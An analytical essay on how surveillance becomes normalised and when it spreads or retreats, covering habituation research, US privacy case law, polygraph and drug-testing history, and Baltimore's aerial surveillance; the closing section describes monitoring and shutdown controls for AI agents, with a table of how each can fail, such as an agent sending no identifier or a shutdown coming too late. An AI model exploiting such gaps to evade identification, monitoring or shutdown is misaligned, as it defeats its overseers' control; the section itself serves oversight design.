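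Selinger and Rhee explain the step from "normal" to "acceptable" by the feelings that go with judging something normal. Suppose two people both think it is wrong to use Facebook, but only one of them thinks it is normal. That person will probably feel less bad about using it and have less reason to quit, and so be less likely to act on the moral belief they share.

Bear and Knobe's finding also limits this argument. If people judge how normal something is partly by how good it is, a practice can become common without seeming fully normal. Scam phone calls, for example, are very common, but hardly anyone finds them acceptable. Prevalence should therefore normalise surveillance most when people already think it harmless or useful.

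Rationalisation is a different mechanism. People like to think of themselves as sensible, decent and in control, and they feel uncomfortable when they keep doing something that doesn't fit this picture. They can either stop or find a reason why it is fine. Nathanael Fast and Arthur Jago, two management scholars whose work *Privacy Nicks* draws on, apply this to people who stay on Facebook despite their misgivings. These people feel stuck because their friends have accounts on few of the alternatives. They may tell themselves that privacy is dead anyway and that only a fool would put up with the surveillance without enjoying the benefits.

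On this account, a person who dislikes surveillance but decides she can't escape it can talk herself into liking it. An authority that gives people no way to avoid surveillance could therefore end up with real support.

A firm that monitors its staff could help to test mere exposure against rationalisation. It could let half its employees switch the monitoring off whenever they liked and give the others no choice. Mere exposure should make employees in both groups like the monitoring more, as long as they keep it on. If people rationalise because they feel stuck, employees who can't switch it off should come to like it more than those who can.

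Selinger and Rhee concluded that results in moral psychology support the claim that widespread surveillance "typically" makes people favourably disposed to it. Two years later, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan wrote that it was still uncertain whether this effect exists, how common and deep it is, and whether it carries over from one setting to another. The later, more cautious view seems better, because the experiments were hardly ever about surveillance.

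### Surveillance realism

Dencik and Cable (2017), in *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, attribute public silence to resignation instead. Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed that British intelligence, and not just the NSA, was collecting ordinary people's communications in bulk. Dencik and Cable wanted to explain why the reaction in Britain was much quieter than in the United States and Germany, where there were protests.

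Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable held ten focus groups with 52 people in England and Wales between February and August 2015. They chose groups that differed in age, income, ethnicity and region, and told participants in advance only that the discussion would be about digital media, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in surveillance. They also interviewed 11 political activists from organisations such as Greenpeace and the Trades Union Congress, avoiding those who specialised in digital rights.

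Dencik and Cable concluded that people felt "widespread resignation, not consent". Participants didn't know what happened to their data and had no control over it, so they uneasily put up with the collection. They call this "surveillance realism", after the writer Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", the sense that capitalism is the only workable system, even among people who think it unjust. Similarly, people who dislike mass surveillance may be unable to picture a society that manages without it.

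The focus groups also showed some signs of habituation. Participants associated surveillance with being watched, often by CCTV cameras, and said little about data collection until the researchers raised it. They may have stopped noticing the collection, or they may never have known about it. Their unease after a reminder could be long-standing resignation or a fresh reaction to something they had forgotten. A focus group can't easily separate these, because the reminder changes what participants are thinking about.

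Dencik and Cable say their groups were not statistically representative, so the study can't show what share of the British public was resigned. It also can't show that resignation had grown, because they spoke to people at only one time. But they cite other research that makes it unlikely that approval explains all of the silence. After the disclosures, Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms and visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism both fell. At least some people who never joined a protest seem to have become more careful about what they looked up.

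Surveys also suggest that Americans can use a technology without being at ease with it. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 79% said they were somewhat or very concerned about how much data companies collected about them, and 64% said the same about the government. About 81% thought the risks of corporate data collection outweighed the benefits. By then, most of them had lived with smartphones and social media for years. A single survey can't rule out that concern had once been even higher, but the results fit resignation much better than the public growing comfortable with surveillance.

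### From the doorbell camera to the police

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan would expect people who live with private surveillance to become more willing to accept police surveillance. Camille Conrey and Craig Haney looked for that connection in *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance* (2024). They first tried out their questionnaire on American psychology students, 131 of whom gave usable answers. They then recruited a paid online sample, matched to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, with 299 usable answers. The students were about 20 years old on average and the online participants about 46, so comparing the two groups gave some check on whether a result depended on who was answering.

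Participants reported how much they used consumer technology that involves surveillance, and what they thought of surveillance by companies, employers and other citizens. People were more accepting of police surveillance if they used more of this technology, thought better of private surveillance, or scored high on "legal authoritarianism", a measure of beliefs such as trust in police and courts and the belief that the law is too lenient.

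This correlation has at least three possible explanations. Using a doorbell camera might make people more comfortable with police cameras, or people who are comfortable with police cameras might be more likely to buy a doorbell camera. Something else, such as a general trust in authority or a liking for gadgets, might lead to both. Conrey and Haney questioned each person once, so their data can't show which attitude came first.

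The correlation is still some evidence that using private surveillance technology makes people accept police surveillance, since finding no connection would have weakened that theory. To get stronger evidence, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they installed a doorbell camera, and compare them with similar people who did not install one.

The best-known months-long study of how people adapt to surveillance is the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, which Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues published in 2012. They put cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households and logged how the residents used their computers, phones and televisions. After six months, they concluded that people can gradually get used to surveillance at home even if they oppose it. They also recorded the steps residents took to get some privacy from the equipment.

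That result supports habituation more than approval, since people adapted to being watched without coming to approve of it. But ten households is a small sample, and anyone who found the prospect unbearable would not have volunteered. The study also lasted only six months, while security cameras took decades to become ordinary.

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan concede that the ideal studies, which would follow people over a long period, have not yet been done. They think lawmakers shouldn't wait for the results, because by then people may already have got used to far more surveillance. That is a reason for caution, and a fairly good one where a new form of surveillance would be hard to undo, but it doesn't make the psychological claim more likely to be true.

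In the meantime, they rely partly on examples. When Google launched Google Glass, its glasses with a built-in camera, in 2013, people who wore them in public became known as "Glassholes", and Google eventually gave up on the product. About ten years later, Apple and Meta had their own face-worn devices with cameras, which met with more excitement than horror. Attitudes may have softened in between, as *Privacy Nicks* suggests. But the products also changed. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses looked like ordinary sunglasses, which may be why people objected less.

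### How small intrusions could lower legal protection

The three also argue that the law helps people get used to surveillance. They define a "privacy nick" as a use of technology that reveals or uses more information about people but carries little risk of immediate harm, and a "privacy chop" as one that carries a serious and immediate risk. They distinguish the two by asking how much the technology reduces the cost of surveillance, how far it departs from existing norms, how much power it gives the watcher and how many people it affects.

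Their main example of a chop is Clearview AI, a company that collected more than three billion images from the internet and let police search them by face. Journalists exposed it in January 2020, and Facebook, Google and others soon ordered it to stop using their data.

Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by scanning its owner's face, is a nick, meaning a small intrusion on privacy. Apple introduced it in 2017. The face data is encrypted and stays on the phone, so Apple has no central database for the police to search. Hartzog and his co-authors accept that the first version was barely an intrusion. They worry that people who scan their faces many times a day will be more willing to accept cameras that pick strangers out of a crowd. Face ID could also make people less willing to accept those cameras, because they may come to expect that their face data never leaves their phones.

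The law mostly ignores small intrusions on privacy. To sue, a person usually has to show a definite harm, and feeling uneasy is not enough. Often she has also agreed to the terms of service. Judges tend to look at one act by one company at a time, so they may never consider the combined effect of hundreds of intrusions.

US courts use the test of a "reasonable expectation of privacy". It comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the government had listened to a man's calls from a closed telephone booth. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the person must have actually expected privacy, and that society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. If both are true, the police are carrying out a search and normally need a warrant. Otherwise, the Fourth Amendment does not restrict them.

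Put together, the steps form a loop:

1. A company or an agency introduces a small intrusion, and the law ignores it.
2. People get used to it and expect a little less privacy.
3. A court has to decide whether a new police method is a search, and asks what privacy people reasonably expect.
4. Because people expect less, the court allows more, and the next intrusion starts from that lower level.

Thermal imaging shows how this could work. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police had pointed a heat-sensing device at a man's home from outside, without a warrant, to look for signs that he was growing marijuana. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search. But Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied partly on the fact that the device was "not in general public use".

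Suppose thermal cameras then become cheap, and homeowners buy them to find draughts. Each purchase reduces privacy only slightly, if at all. After some years, people know that any neighbour might own one and stop thinking of the heat from their walls as private. The police point a camera at another house, and this time the government's lawyers argue that the device is in general public use. If the court agrees, the police no longer need a warrant, although the camera reveals as much about the home as it did in 2001.

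Justice John Paul Stevens raised this problem in his dissent. He called the criterion "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy will probably grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get, which is just when the protection would disappear. He also pointed out that the majority had not explained how much use counts as general.

The last step in this example is still a prediction. In the real case, the Court protected the home, and it later limited police access to phone location records in *Carpenter*. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argues that judges regularly raise protection in this way to restore the earlier balance when a new tool gives the police more power. Hartzog and his co-authors reply that no such adjustment is possible under current law, which seems too strong given these rulings. Their claim is more convincing if it is limited to nicks, since both cases involved powers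 striking enough to reach the Supreme Court.

### Did people expect more privacy after *Riley*?

Lawyers have worried about a version of this loop since the 1970s. If courts protect only the privacy people expect, and those expectations depend on what courts protect, then the test is circular and the government can lower expectations just by announcing more surveillance. *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, by Kugler and Strahilevitz, lists judges and scholars of very different politics who share this worry, then tests whether people's expectations follow the law.

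Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz studied the effect of *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was clear, unanimous, surprising and widely reported, which made an effect easier to detect. They surveyed people just before the ruling, just after it, and one and two years later, weighting the samples to match the US census.

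Just after the ruling, people expected slightly more privacy in the contents of their phones. The change appeared only among the 40% who said they had heard of the decision, and it did not extend to related questions about privacy. A year later, expectations had returned to their level before the ruling, and they were still there after two years. Kugler and Strahilevitz concluded that popular expectations are much more stable than most judges and scholars had assumed.

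This is evidence against the step in the loop where a court ruling quickly changes how much privacy people expect. If even *Riley* had no lasting effect, an obscure decision about thermal cameras is unlikely to have one. A government that wanted to lower expectations of privacy would probably need to do more than win a case and publicise it.

The study does not test the step that matters most to Hartzog and his co-authors, that everyday exposure lowers people's expectations of privacy. They think people form these expectations through their phones, their doorbells and the cameras at work, and most people never read a court opinion. The return to the old level after *Riley* is compatible with this, since something other than the law must have held expectations steady.

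*Riley* also gave people more privacy protection. People might react differently to losing privacy, so the surveys can't show how expectations would change after a ruling that favoured the police. Two years is also a short time. Kugler and Strahilevitz distinguish a "strong" version of circularity, in which people hear about a decision on the news and adjust quickly, from a "weak" one, in which a change in the law filters through police practice and popular culture over decades. They tested only the strong version, but most of the normalisation that worries privacy scholars would be slow.

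Their data raise one difficulty for the argument that small intrusions wear down people's expectations of privacy. Americans kept using their smartphones for the two years after *Riley*, and by the end they expected as much privacy in them as at the start. If small intrusions do wear down expectations, they either take longer than two years or affect only some of them. People may, for example, get used to advertisers tracking them online and still expect the police not to read their messages.

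### Judges usually guess

Kugler and Strahilevitz think courts should use surveys to find out what people expect. If expectations are stable, a survey could correct judges who are out of touch. The Supreme Court sometimes relies on public expectations and sometimes treats them as irrelevant. When it relies on them, the justices make educated guesses about what the public expects. Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025) found that few courts have embraced empirical research in their opinions, even though it could improve their reasoning.

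If judges guess what the public expects, the third step of the loop depends more on their own expectations than on the public's. Justice Samuel Alito acknowledged in 2012 that judges are apt to confuse their own expectations of privacy with a reasonable person's. Judges carry phones and walk past cameras too, so a court could lower its standard because its members had got used to a kind of monitoring, even if surveys showed that most people had not.

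The threshold can also move without any change in expectations. Matthew Tokson and Ari Waldman, two legal scholars cited in *Privacy Nicks*, point out that courts often compare a new technology with an older one they have already allowed. The difference then looks small, and the judges may never consider the whole effect on privacy. In *Maryland v. King*, for example, the majority compared a cheek swab with fingerprinting. The "general public use" criterion in *Kyllo* could also move the threshold this way, because a lawyer could try to meet it with sales figures alone. The surveys around *Riley* are not evidence against either process.

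Judges can protect privacy even when people have stopped expecting it. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on national television that officers would enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court wrote that their lowered expectations could not decide the case, and that judges would have to ask what privacy people ought to have. This approach works best against a sudden and obvious change. If expectations fall slowly, through hundreds of products that people chose to buy, a judge may not realise that there is anything to correct.

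European law depends less on what people expect. The British ruling on GPS tags for migrants and the judgment in *S and Marper* depended instead on whether the authorities could justify collecting or keeping the data. When an agency has to justify a control in this way, it helps much less in court that the public has got used to the control, though the agency may still find a new law easier to get through parliament.

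## Where monitoring did not spread, and where it began elsewhere

People can turn against a control after living with it for years. American employers gave lie-detector tests to large numbers of job applicants until Congress banned most of the tests in 1988. Many companies that started testing workers for drugs in the 1980s and 1990s later stopped. Baltimore gave up its surveillance planes after a six-month trial. Other kinds of monitoring began with airline pilots, bankers or paying customers, who all had more power than the welfare claimants and prisoners that Eubanks and Doctorow describe.

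### Lie detectors at work

A polygraph, or lie detector, records changes in a person's circulation, breathing and skin while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then judges from the chart whether the answers were honest. The method works only if lying produces particular emotions and those emotions produce particular changes in the body.

Employers used polygraph tests mainly to screen applicants. The Christian Science Monitor's *Polygraph Tests* reported that nearly 2 million American job applicants had to take one in a single year. By the most conservative estimates, about 300,000 law-abiding people failed. Applicants who refused could hardly expect to get the job. The people who ordered the tests rarely had to take them. In the House debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (1987), Matthew Martinez, the California congressman in charge of the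 bill, said that managers and white-collar officials were in practice exempt.

Trade unions led the opposition. The American Polygraph Association (1988), which represents examiners, complained that labour had "incessantly lobbied" against the test. After winning favourable laws in more than twenty states, unions pursued a national law as the quickest way to a ban. They also had scientific support. Martinez told the House that the American Medical Association and the American Psychological Association had testified that the lie detector had no scientific basis.

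Private companies opposed the bill, especially those worried about employee theft. The Department of Justice also opposed it, arguing that states should regulate polygraphs and that 34 of them already had laws on honesty tests. Some congressmen proposed minimum standards instead of a ban. James Jeffords of Vermont replied that state regulation had failed, partly because employers could test workers in one state and then transfer them to another.

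The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* stops most private employers from requiring, requesting or even suggesting a lie-detector test. Workers and job applicants can't sign this protection away, except when they settle a legal claim. This deals with the problem of people agreeing under threat, which also makes consent to an ankle tag hard to interpret.

The ban eliminated 85% of the polygraph tests then in use, according to *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (Cross, 1989). It did not apply to federal, state or local government. Private employers could still test some applicants for security work or for jobs handling controlled drugs, and could ask an employee they reasonably suspected of a particular theft to take a test. The Act covers only employment, so it doesn't protect people on probation from court-ordered polygraph tests.

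Employers began to look for other ways to screen people. Cross mentions more background checks, pre-recorded telephone interviews and written honesty tests, which the Act still allowed. Congress got rid of a device that didn't work well, but employers kept trying to judge applicants' honesty. This was a real retreat from monitoring for the 300,000 or more honest people who had failed each year, but a smaller one for anybody who objects to employers probing applicants' honesty at all.

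### The rise and decline of workplace drug testing

During the polygraph debate, Tom DeLay of Texas argued that if Congress banned lie detectors because they made mistakes, it should ban drug tests too. Congress did not ban drug tests, and in 1988 it passed the Drug-Free Workplace Act, which the American Management Association (1996) lists among the key dates in the growth of drug testing.

In 1986 Reagan ordered federal agencies to set up urine testing, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights advocacy group. Some large companies were already testing employees for drugs. *Prevalence of drug testing in the workplace* (Hartwell, Steele and colleagues, 1996) cites a study in which 18% of Fortune 500 companies tested employees in 1985. Its own telephone survey found that 48% of private worksites with at least 50 full-time employees tested for drugs in 1992–93, compared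 with 16% in 1988.

The American Management Association also surveyed its members, which are mostly larger firms. Drug Policy Facts' *Trends in Prevalence of Employee Drug Testing* gives these figures from its surveys:

| Share of companies testing | 1991 | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 63% | 81% | 66% | 62% |
| New hires | 48% | 68% | 61% | 54.5% |
| Current employees | 52% | 70% | 47% | 44.3% |

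The date of the peak is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Workplace Drug Testing on the Rise* (1993) reported a figure of 85% from the same association, higher than the association's supposed record of 81% in 1996. But the later fall is large enough that some inconsistency in the surveys would not explain it.

The fall in drug testing also seems to have continued. NORML's *Federal Report* (2022), from a group that campaigns to legalise marijuana, cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey from July to September 2021 in which about 16% of private employers reported testing. This figure can't be compared directly with the 48% of 1992–93, which left out small worksites, and only 2% of those tested anyone in 1988. NORML puts the fall since 1996 at nearly half.

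Congress ended most polygraph tests, but no court or legislature ended drug testing. Employers gave it up for reasons that changed over time. The Los Angeles Times' *Employers Begin to Rely Less on Drug Tests* (1994) reported that they worried about lawsuits over privacy and wrongful dismissal, and about the cost of tests that few workers failed. In *Drug Testing Declines Among Private Employers* (2001), the association's research director, Eric Greenberg, blamed a tight job market and a surge of applicants who refused to be tested. *Employers' use of drug screening on the decline* (2005), in ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, gave similar reasons: companies needed qualified workers and wanted to cut costs.

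Filter's *Feds’ Survey Reveals Which Industries Drug-Test Employees the Most* links the long decline to states ending marijuana prohibition. This can't explain much of the fall between 1996 and 2004, when no state had yet legalised recreational use, but it fits the later years better. Filter's *Positive Drug Tests for US Workers Reportedly Hit 20-Year High* reports that in 2021 the share of samples that laboratories tested for THC, the main active substance in cannabis, fell by 6.7% nationally and by more than 10% in states where recreational use was legal. That year Amazon announced it would stop testing most employees for cannabis.

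Current employees benefited first. Between 1996 and 2004 the share of companies testing them fell by about 26 percentage points, almost twice the fall for new hires. An employee can sue for wrongful dismissal, while an applicant who fails a test usually just doesn't get hired. A shortage of workers helped applicants too, as Doctorow says it once protected Amazon's programmers. But workers protected only by a tight labour market may lose that protection in the next recession, whereas the polygraph ban applies whatever the unemployment rate.

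Hartwell and colleagues' data only partly support the idea that weaker groups are monitored more. On average, 23% of employees had a college degree at worksites that tested, compared with 31% at those that didn't. About 70% of worksites in mining and construction tested, compared with 23% in finance, insurance and property. Manual workers faced more testing, but being drunk or drugged is also more dangerous when operating a crane than when doing clerical work. The average share of minority employees was the same at both kinds of worksite. Union members made up 16% of employees at worksites that tested, compared with 9% at those that didn't. Unions probably didn't cause this, since large worksites and transport firms tested more for other reasons, but having a union evidently did not guarantee that a workplace would be free of tests.

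### Planes over Baltimore

In August 2016 people in Baltimore learned from the news that planes had been photographing their city for months. The police had hired a company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, without telling the public, and they stopped the flights after an outcry. In December 2019 a new commissioner publicly announced a second attempt. The initial request was for about $3.7 million, and Arnold Ventures, a private philanthropic organisation, sponsored the contract, so the money did not come from the city's budget.

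The Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) describes how Baltimore's aerial surveillance system worked. Several planes took one picture a second, and each picture covered about 32 square miles. Together the planes covered around 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day, weather permitting. Each person appeared as a single pixel, so analysts could not recognise anyone from the aerial pictures alone. But after a shooting, they could track people backwards and forwards in time from the scene to see where they had come from and where they went. They could then add pictures from street cameras and number-plate readers along the route.

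The main objectors were local activists, who sued about a week after the city signed the contract. One of them, Erricka Bridgeford, led a campaign against gun violence and went to the scenes of shootings soon after they happened, so the analysts were more likely to track her than most people. Activists like these would have struggled to fund a constitutional case alone, but ACLU lawyers represented them. Organisations as different as the NAACP's legal fund and the conservative FreedomWorks Foundation supported a rehearing.

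A district judge refused to stop the flights, and a divided panel of three appeal judges agreed with him in November 2020. In June 2021 the full appeal court reversed that decision by eight votes to seven. The Maryland State Bar Association's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All* counts six separate opinions. The majority held that looking at the data was a search, because it let police work out the whole of people's movements, and that running the programme without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment.

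By then the planes had been on the ground for almost eight months. The trial flights ended in October 2020 with mixed results, a mayor who opposed the programme took office in December, and the city cancelled the contract in February. So local politics stopped the flights, and the ruling made it harder to start them again. The lawsuit may have added to the political pressure, but we can't tell how much from the dates.

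The ruling still mattered for the data the police had kept. The police had said they would keep unused images for only 45 days, but an audit by the Policing Project at New York University found that they kept most of them for longer. If the police asked about one incident that the cameras had caught, the company stored all of that day's images indefinitely and could use them in other cases. In early 2021 the police and the company deleted most of the images but kept 14.2% of them, nearly a million cropped pictures.

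It is hard to say which group this surveillance started with. The planes covered rich and poor districts alike, but Creative Good's *The spy plane and the "problem of experimentation"* (2025), a newsletter about the sociologist Ben Snyder's book on the planes, says the cameras were trained mostly on Black neighbourhoods. It adds that whatever companies launch on the vulnerable eventually reaches everyone, and mentions New York police sending up drones in 2025. This has the same gap as Eubanks's step from benefit cards to the NSA, because the newsletter doesn't show that Baltimore's planes influenced New York's police, who may have wanted drones anyway.

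### When "average Americans" are the target

Monitoring meets more resistance as it reaches more people, which fits the law professor Mary Anne Franks's argument in *Democratic Surveillance* (2017). She argues that Americans long tolerated close surveillance of Black people, poor people and women, and that a broad privacy movement appeared only when ordinary and powerful people became targets as well. She quotes Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, who saw a "hidden blessing" in the discovery of mass surveillance, because majorities oppose it when "average Americans" are the target.

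Franks draws on the legal scholar Derrick Bell, who argued that white Americans supported racial equality only as far as it served, or at least did not conflict with, their own interests. By analogy, she expects privacy reforms to protect the powerful and do little for the people who have been watched longest. She thinks this is bad for everybody, because those people understand surveillance best and could lead the opposition to it.

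Eubanks predicts that a control tested on the poor will reach everyone. If Franks is right, it may instead stop spreading at the first group able to object, and stay in use on those who cannot. Ankle tags seem to fit Franks's argument so far, since the general public does not wear them.

The polygraph ban partly supports her argument. Congress acted after the test had reached millions of ordinary job-seekers, and the law left people on probation unprotected. The seat-belt interlock of 1974 fits even better, since it annoyed nearly everyone who bought a new car. Baltimore fits less well. The people who sued the police worked in the city's most violent districts, and the ruling protects everyone who lives in the city. *S and Marper* is another exception, because two people without majority support won a ruling against Britain's DNA rules. Courts can sometimes protect a small group when a legislature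 would not, if someone funds the case.

### Pilots and bankers

Some people are monitored first because they have power over others. An airliner carries one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound, so that investigators can work out what caused a crash. Airline pilots are skilled, hard to replace and usually in a union, but they accept the recorders as part of a job in which one mistake can kill hundreds of passengers.

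Banks also record many of their traders' phone calls and use software to search trades and messages for signs of insider dealing or market manipulation. European Union rules require investment firms to record calls about clients' orders. Traders may be far richer than anyone who checks their calls, but a trader can do more damage in one call than most employees could in a year.

In both cases people submit to monitoring to get or keep a job, as applicants did with the polygraph. A pilot who hates the recorder can avoid it only by finding other work. Pilots differ, though, because they could bargain over how the recordings would be used. US law bars federal accident investigators from releasing cockpit audio, though they can publish relevant parts of a transcript. Few people with ankle tags have any say over who sees the record of their movements.

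This kind of monitoring can also reach the public. Most new cars now have a recorder, simpler than an aircraft's flight recorder, that stores a few seconds of data around a crash. The similarity doesn't prove that one led to the other, since carmakers needed electronic sensors for air bags anyway and could easily store some of their readings.

### Monitoring that people buy

Other people pay to be monitored. A runner, for example, buys a watch that records her pulse and route. Paik, Mays and colleagues (2020) note in *Invasive Yet Inevitable?* that more and more people are installing smart cameras at home and buying kits to analyse their own DNA. Lyon (2017) argues in *Surveillance Culture* that an account of surveillance today has to include the surveillance people start themselves, as well as what governments and companies do to them.

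The first buyers of a new gadget need money to spare, and they can return it if they don't like it. Sellers therefore have to make the product pleasant, whereas ankle tags are not designed to please the people who wear them. *Privacy Nicks* describes Just Walk Out, a system Amazon tried in some Whole Foods shops. Cameras and sensors record what customers pick up, and Amazon charges their accounts after they leave. Customers can sign in with a palm or, if that seems too intrusive, with a code on their phone, or they can skip signing in and pay at a self-service till.

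Amazon sold home-security cameras under the Ring brand, and in 2020 it announced one for cars. The driver could start a recording by saying "Alexa, I'm getting pulled over". This looks like a way for drivers to monitor the police, and some may well want it for that. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan suspect that Amazon was also using public anger about policing to sell more cameras.

But only the buyer volunteers to be monitored. A doorbell camera also records the neighbours, the postman and the cleaner, who can hardly ask her employer to take it down. DNA kits similarly reveal information about the buyer's relatives. Monitoring can therefore start with well-off customers and still reach people who are in no position to refuse.

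These cases refute the strongest version of the claim, that all sweeping surveillance begins among people with few rights. They are weaker evidence against the more modest version, that controls often begin there because nobody has to be persuaded. Monitoring seems to take several routes. An authority can impose a control on people who depend on it, a profession can accept one because its members could harm others, or a company can sell one to people who want it. The route may affect the terms of the control more than how far it eventually spreads. Pilots got limits on the use of their recordings and Amazon's customers got another way to pay, while migrants with ankle tags had to choose between the tag and detention or deportation.

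### Seven factors behind normalisation

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan list seven structural factors that they think predictably make surveillance normal and keep it growing. They take them from Selinger and Rhee's essay on normalisation:

1. Governments and companies have strong incentives to watch people in every major part of life.
2. Upgrading surveillance tools takes less and less money and time.
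3. Privacy law has large gaps. In the United States, for example, it tends to restrict how organisations use data more than whether they collect it.
4. Secrecy keeps the public poorly informed, despite the efforts of journalists and lawyers.
5. Much of the harm falls on people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and other marginalised groups, whom the majority seldom thinks about.
6. Emergencies such as terrorist attacks and epidemics justify temporary measures that turn out to last.
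7. Salesmanship makes the immediate benefits much easier to see than the long-term harms.

The list describes the conditions in which surveillance grows well, and the fifth factor is close to Franks's argument. But most of the factors describe a whole society, so they can't explain why the same society restricts one control and encourages another. In 1988 American employers had the same incentives, privacy law and public for polygraphs as for drug tests, but Congress banned most employer polygraph tests and encouraged drug tests.

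### Six conditions of spread

Comparing individual controls requires conditions that some can meet and others can fail. The six below synthesize the seven factors and the cases, though none of the works cited proposes them as a set.

1. **The first group cannot refuse.** This includes people who can refuse only by giving up something they badly need, such as release from jail.
2. **Adding another case is cheap.** A phone app meets this condition better than an ankle tag does.
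3. **The benefits are easy to show and the costs are scattered.** A DNA match that solves a murder makes the news, while each person in the database loses only a little privacy.
4. **An amendment is enough to enlarge the covered group.** Somebody can change a list of offences, a company policy or a contract without having to justify the whole system again.
5. **A seller or an agency gains from enlargement.** GEO takes in more money when ICE uses more ankle monitors, and police get more matches from a larger database.
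6. **The next group meets little daily friction or cannot organise.** A cheek swab is over in a minute. A breath test before every journey is a nuisance, but convicted drink-drivers are unlikely to win much sympathy if they campaign against it.

The table applies them to nine controls. A question mark means the evidence is thin or a reasonable person could judge the cell differently. "Next group" means the people an authority or company would add next, who may not be the general public.

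| Control | 1. Cannot refuse | 2. Cheap to add | 3. Clear benefit, scattered cost | 4. Amendment enough | 5. Somebody gains | 6. Little friction or no organisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle tags | yes | no? | no? | yes | yes | yes | grew among people under supervision |
| DNA databases | yes | yes? | yes | yes | yes | yes | grew, but Britain deleted many profiles |
| Alcohol interlocks for offenders | yes | no? | no? | yes | yes? | yes | grew from repeat to first offenders |
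| Flight recorders | no | no? | yes | yes? | no? | yes? | became standard on airliners |
| Home cameras | no | yes | yes | not needed | yes | yes | grew through sales |
| Workplace drug tests | varies | yes | yes? | yes | yes | yes? | grew, then declined |
| Workplace polygraphs | yes? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | mostly banned in private firms |
| Baltimore's planes | yes | yes? | no? | yes? | yes | yes? | stopped |
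| Seat-belt interlock, 1974 | no | yes? | no? | not needed | no? | no | banned |

The first condition, which Eubanks and Doctorow emphasize most, is a weak predictor of whether monitoring spreads. Home cameras spread without it, and Baltimore's surveillance flights stopped even though nobody on the ground could opt out. The condition may affect how easily a control is introduced more than how far it spreads. Drug testing suggests that the condition also has to last, since employers tested less when applicants could more easily turn down jobs.

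The sixth condition fits the cases better, since it holds for the five controls that grew and kept most of that growth, and fails for the two that Congress banned. It may also explain why the use of tags and offenders' interlocks grew even though the burden falls on a few people. A heavy burden on a few people does not stop a control if they have no union, few votes and little public sympathy.

Baltimore's aerial surveillance programme ended even though it met most of the conditions for spreading, including that residents going about their day would not have noticed the planes. Its weakness was that the police could not show clear results from the trial, just as the lie detector's supporters could not show that it worked. But weak evidence doesn't always stop a control, and some American tagging schemes have never been evaluated. Baltimore might also have kept its planes if a different mayor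 had won.

### What nine chosen cases can prove

Home cameras are enough to show that widespread monitoring doesn't have to start with people who can't refuse, and the polygraph shows that laws can still cut back a control after it has reached millions of workers. But hand-picked cases can't show how often either happens. A failure as well documented as Baltimore's is probably unusual, because most schemes that cities drop don't lead to a ruling by fifteen judges.

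The fit between the conditions and the outcomes is also weaker evidence than it looks. The conditions were written after the outcomes were known, so a fairly good match is to be expected. Knowing the outcome makes it tempting to fill a doubtful cell with the answer that fits. And six conditions that can each be met or not allow 64 combinations, so nine cases can't show which conditions matter or whether some matter only together. For instance, flight recorders and home cameras both fail the first condition and meet the third, but the table can't show whether meeting the third made up for failing the first.

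A fairer test would start before the outcomes are known. Researchers could list every surveillance contract that a sample of cities signed in one year, have several people rate each contract against the six conditions, and check ten years later which had grown. The rule on impaired driving offers a smaller test much sooner. The sixth condition implies that the rule's survival depends on how often the sensors prevent sober people from driving. If NHTSA required a system that regularly stranded sober people, and Congress let the requirement stand for years, the sixth condition would deserve much less weight.

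## How AI agents are monitored, logged and stopped

Companies now treat AI agents in some of the ways that authorities treat people who wear electronic tags or drive with ignition interlocks. The companies identify and monitor agents, log their actions, and block some actions until a person approves them. They can also switch an agent off.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes three kinds of measure for finding out what agents are doing: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It focuses on agents already in use, because tests before release cannot show which tools a user will later connect. Permission checks, approval gates and shutdowns restrict an agent rather than reveal what it does. One ordinary task can involve all six controls.

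### Paying one invoice

Suppose a building firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The firm gets the agent from an accounting-software company, which is the deployer, and that company rents the underlying model from an AI developer. A scaffolding supplier emails an invoice for £4,800. The agent has to open the email, compare the invoice with the firm's order and ask the bank to pay.

| Control | What it records or blocks | Who operates it | How it can fail |
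|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | tells the bank that an agent is asking, and perhaps which one | the deployer attaches it and the bank checks it | the agent sends none, or somebody copies it |
| Permission check | blocks payments above a limit or to unknown suppliers | the firm, the deployer or the bank | a harmful payment falls within the limits |
| Real-time monitor | flags or stops suspicious actions | the deployer or the bank, mostly with software | it misses a problem or flags an ordinary payment |
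| Approval gate | blocks the payment until a person agrees | the firm's bookkeeper | she agrees without checking |
| Log entry | records what the agent received and did | the deployer and the bank, separately | it lacks detail, or somebody deletes it too soon |
| Shutdown | blocks whatever the agent would do next | the firm, the deployer or the model's developer | it comes after the money has gone |

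When an AI agent contacts a bank, its request can carry an identifier. The simplest kind shows only that an AI agent sent the request. A more specific kind identifies the particular agent and can come with what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, which might list the agent's user, its tools and the results of safety tests. The bank could then refuse agents that don't meet its security standards. If the agent turned out to be running a scam, a regulator could use the card to find the deployer and ask it to investigate.

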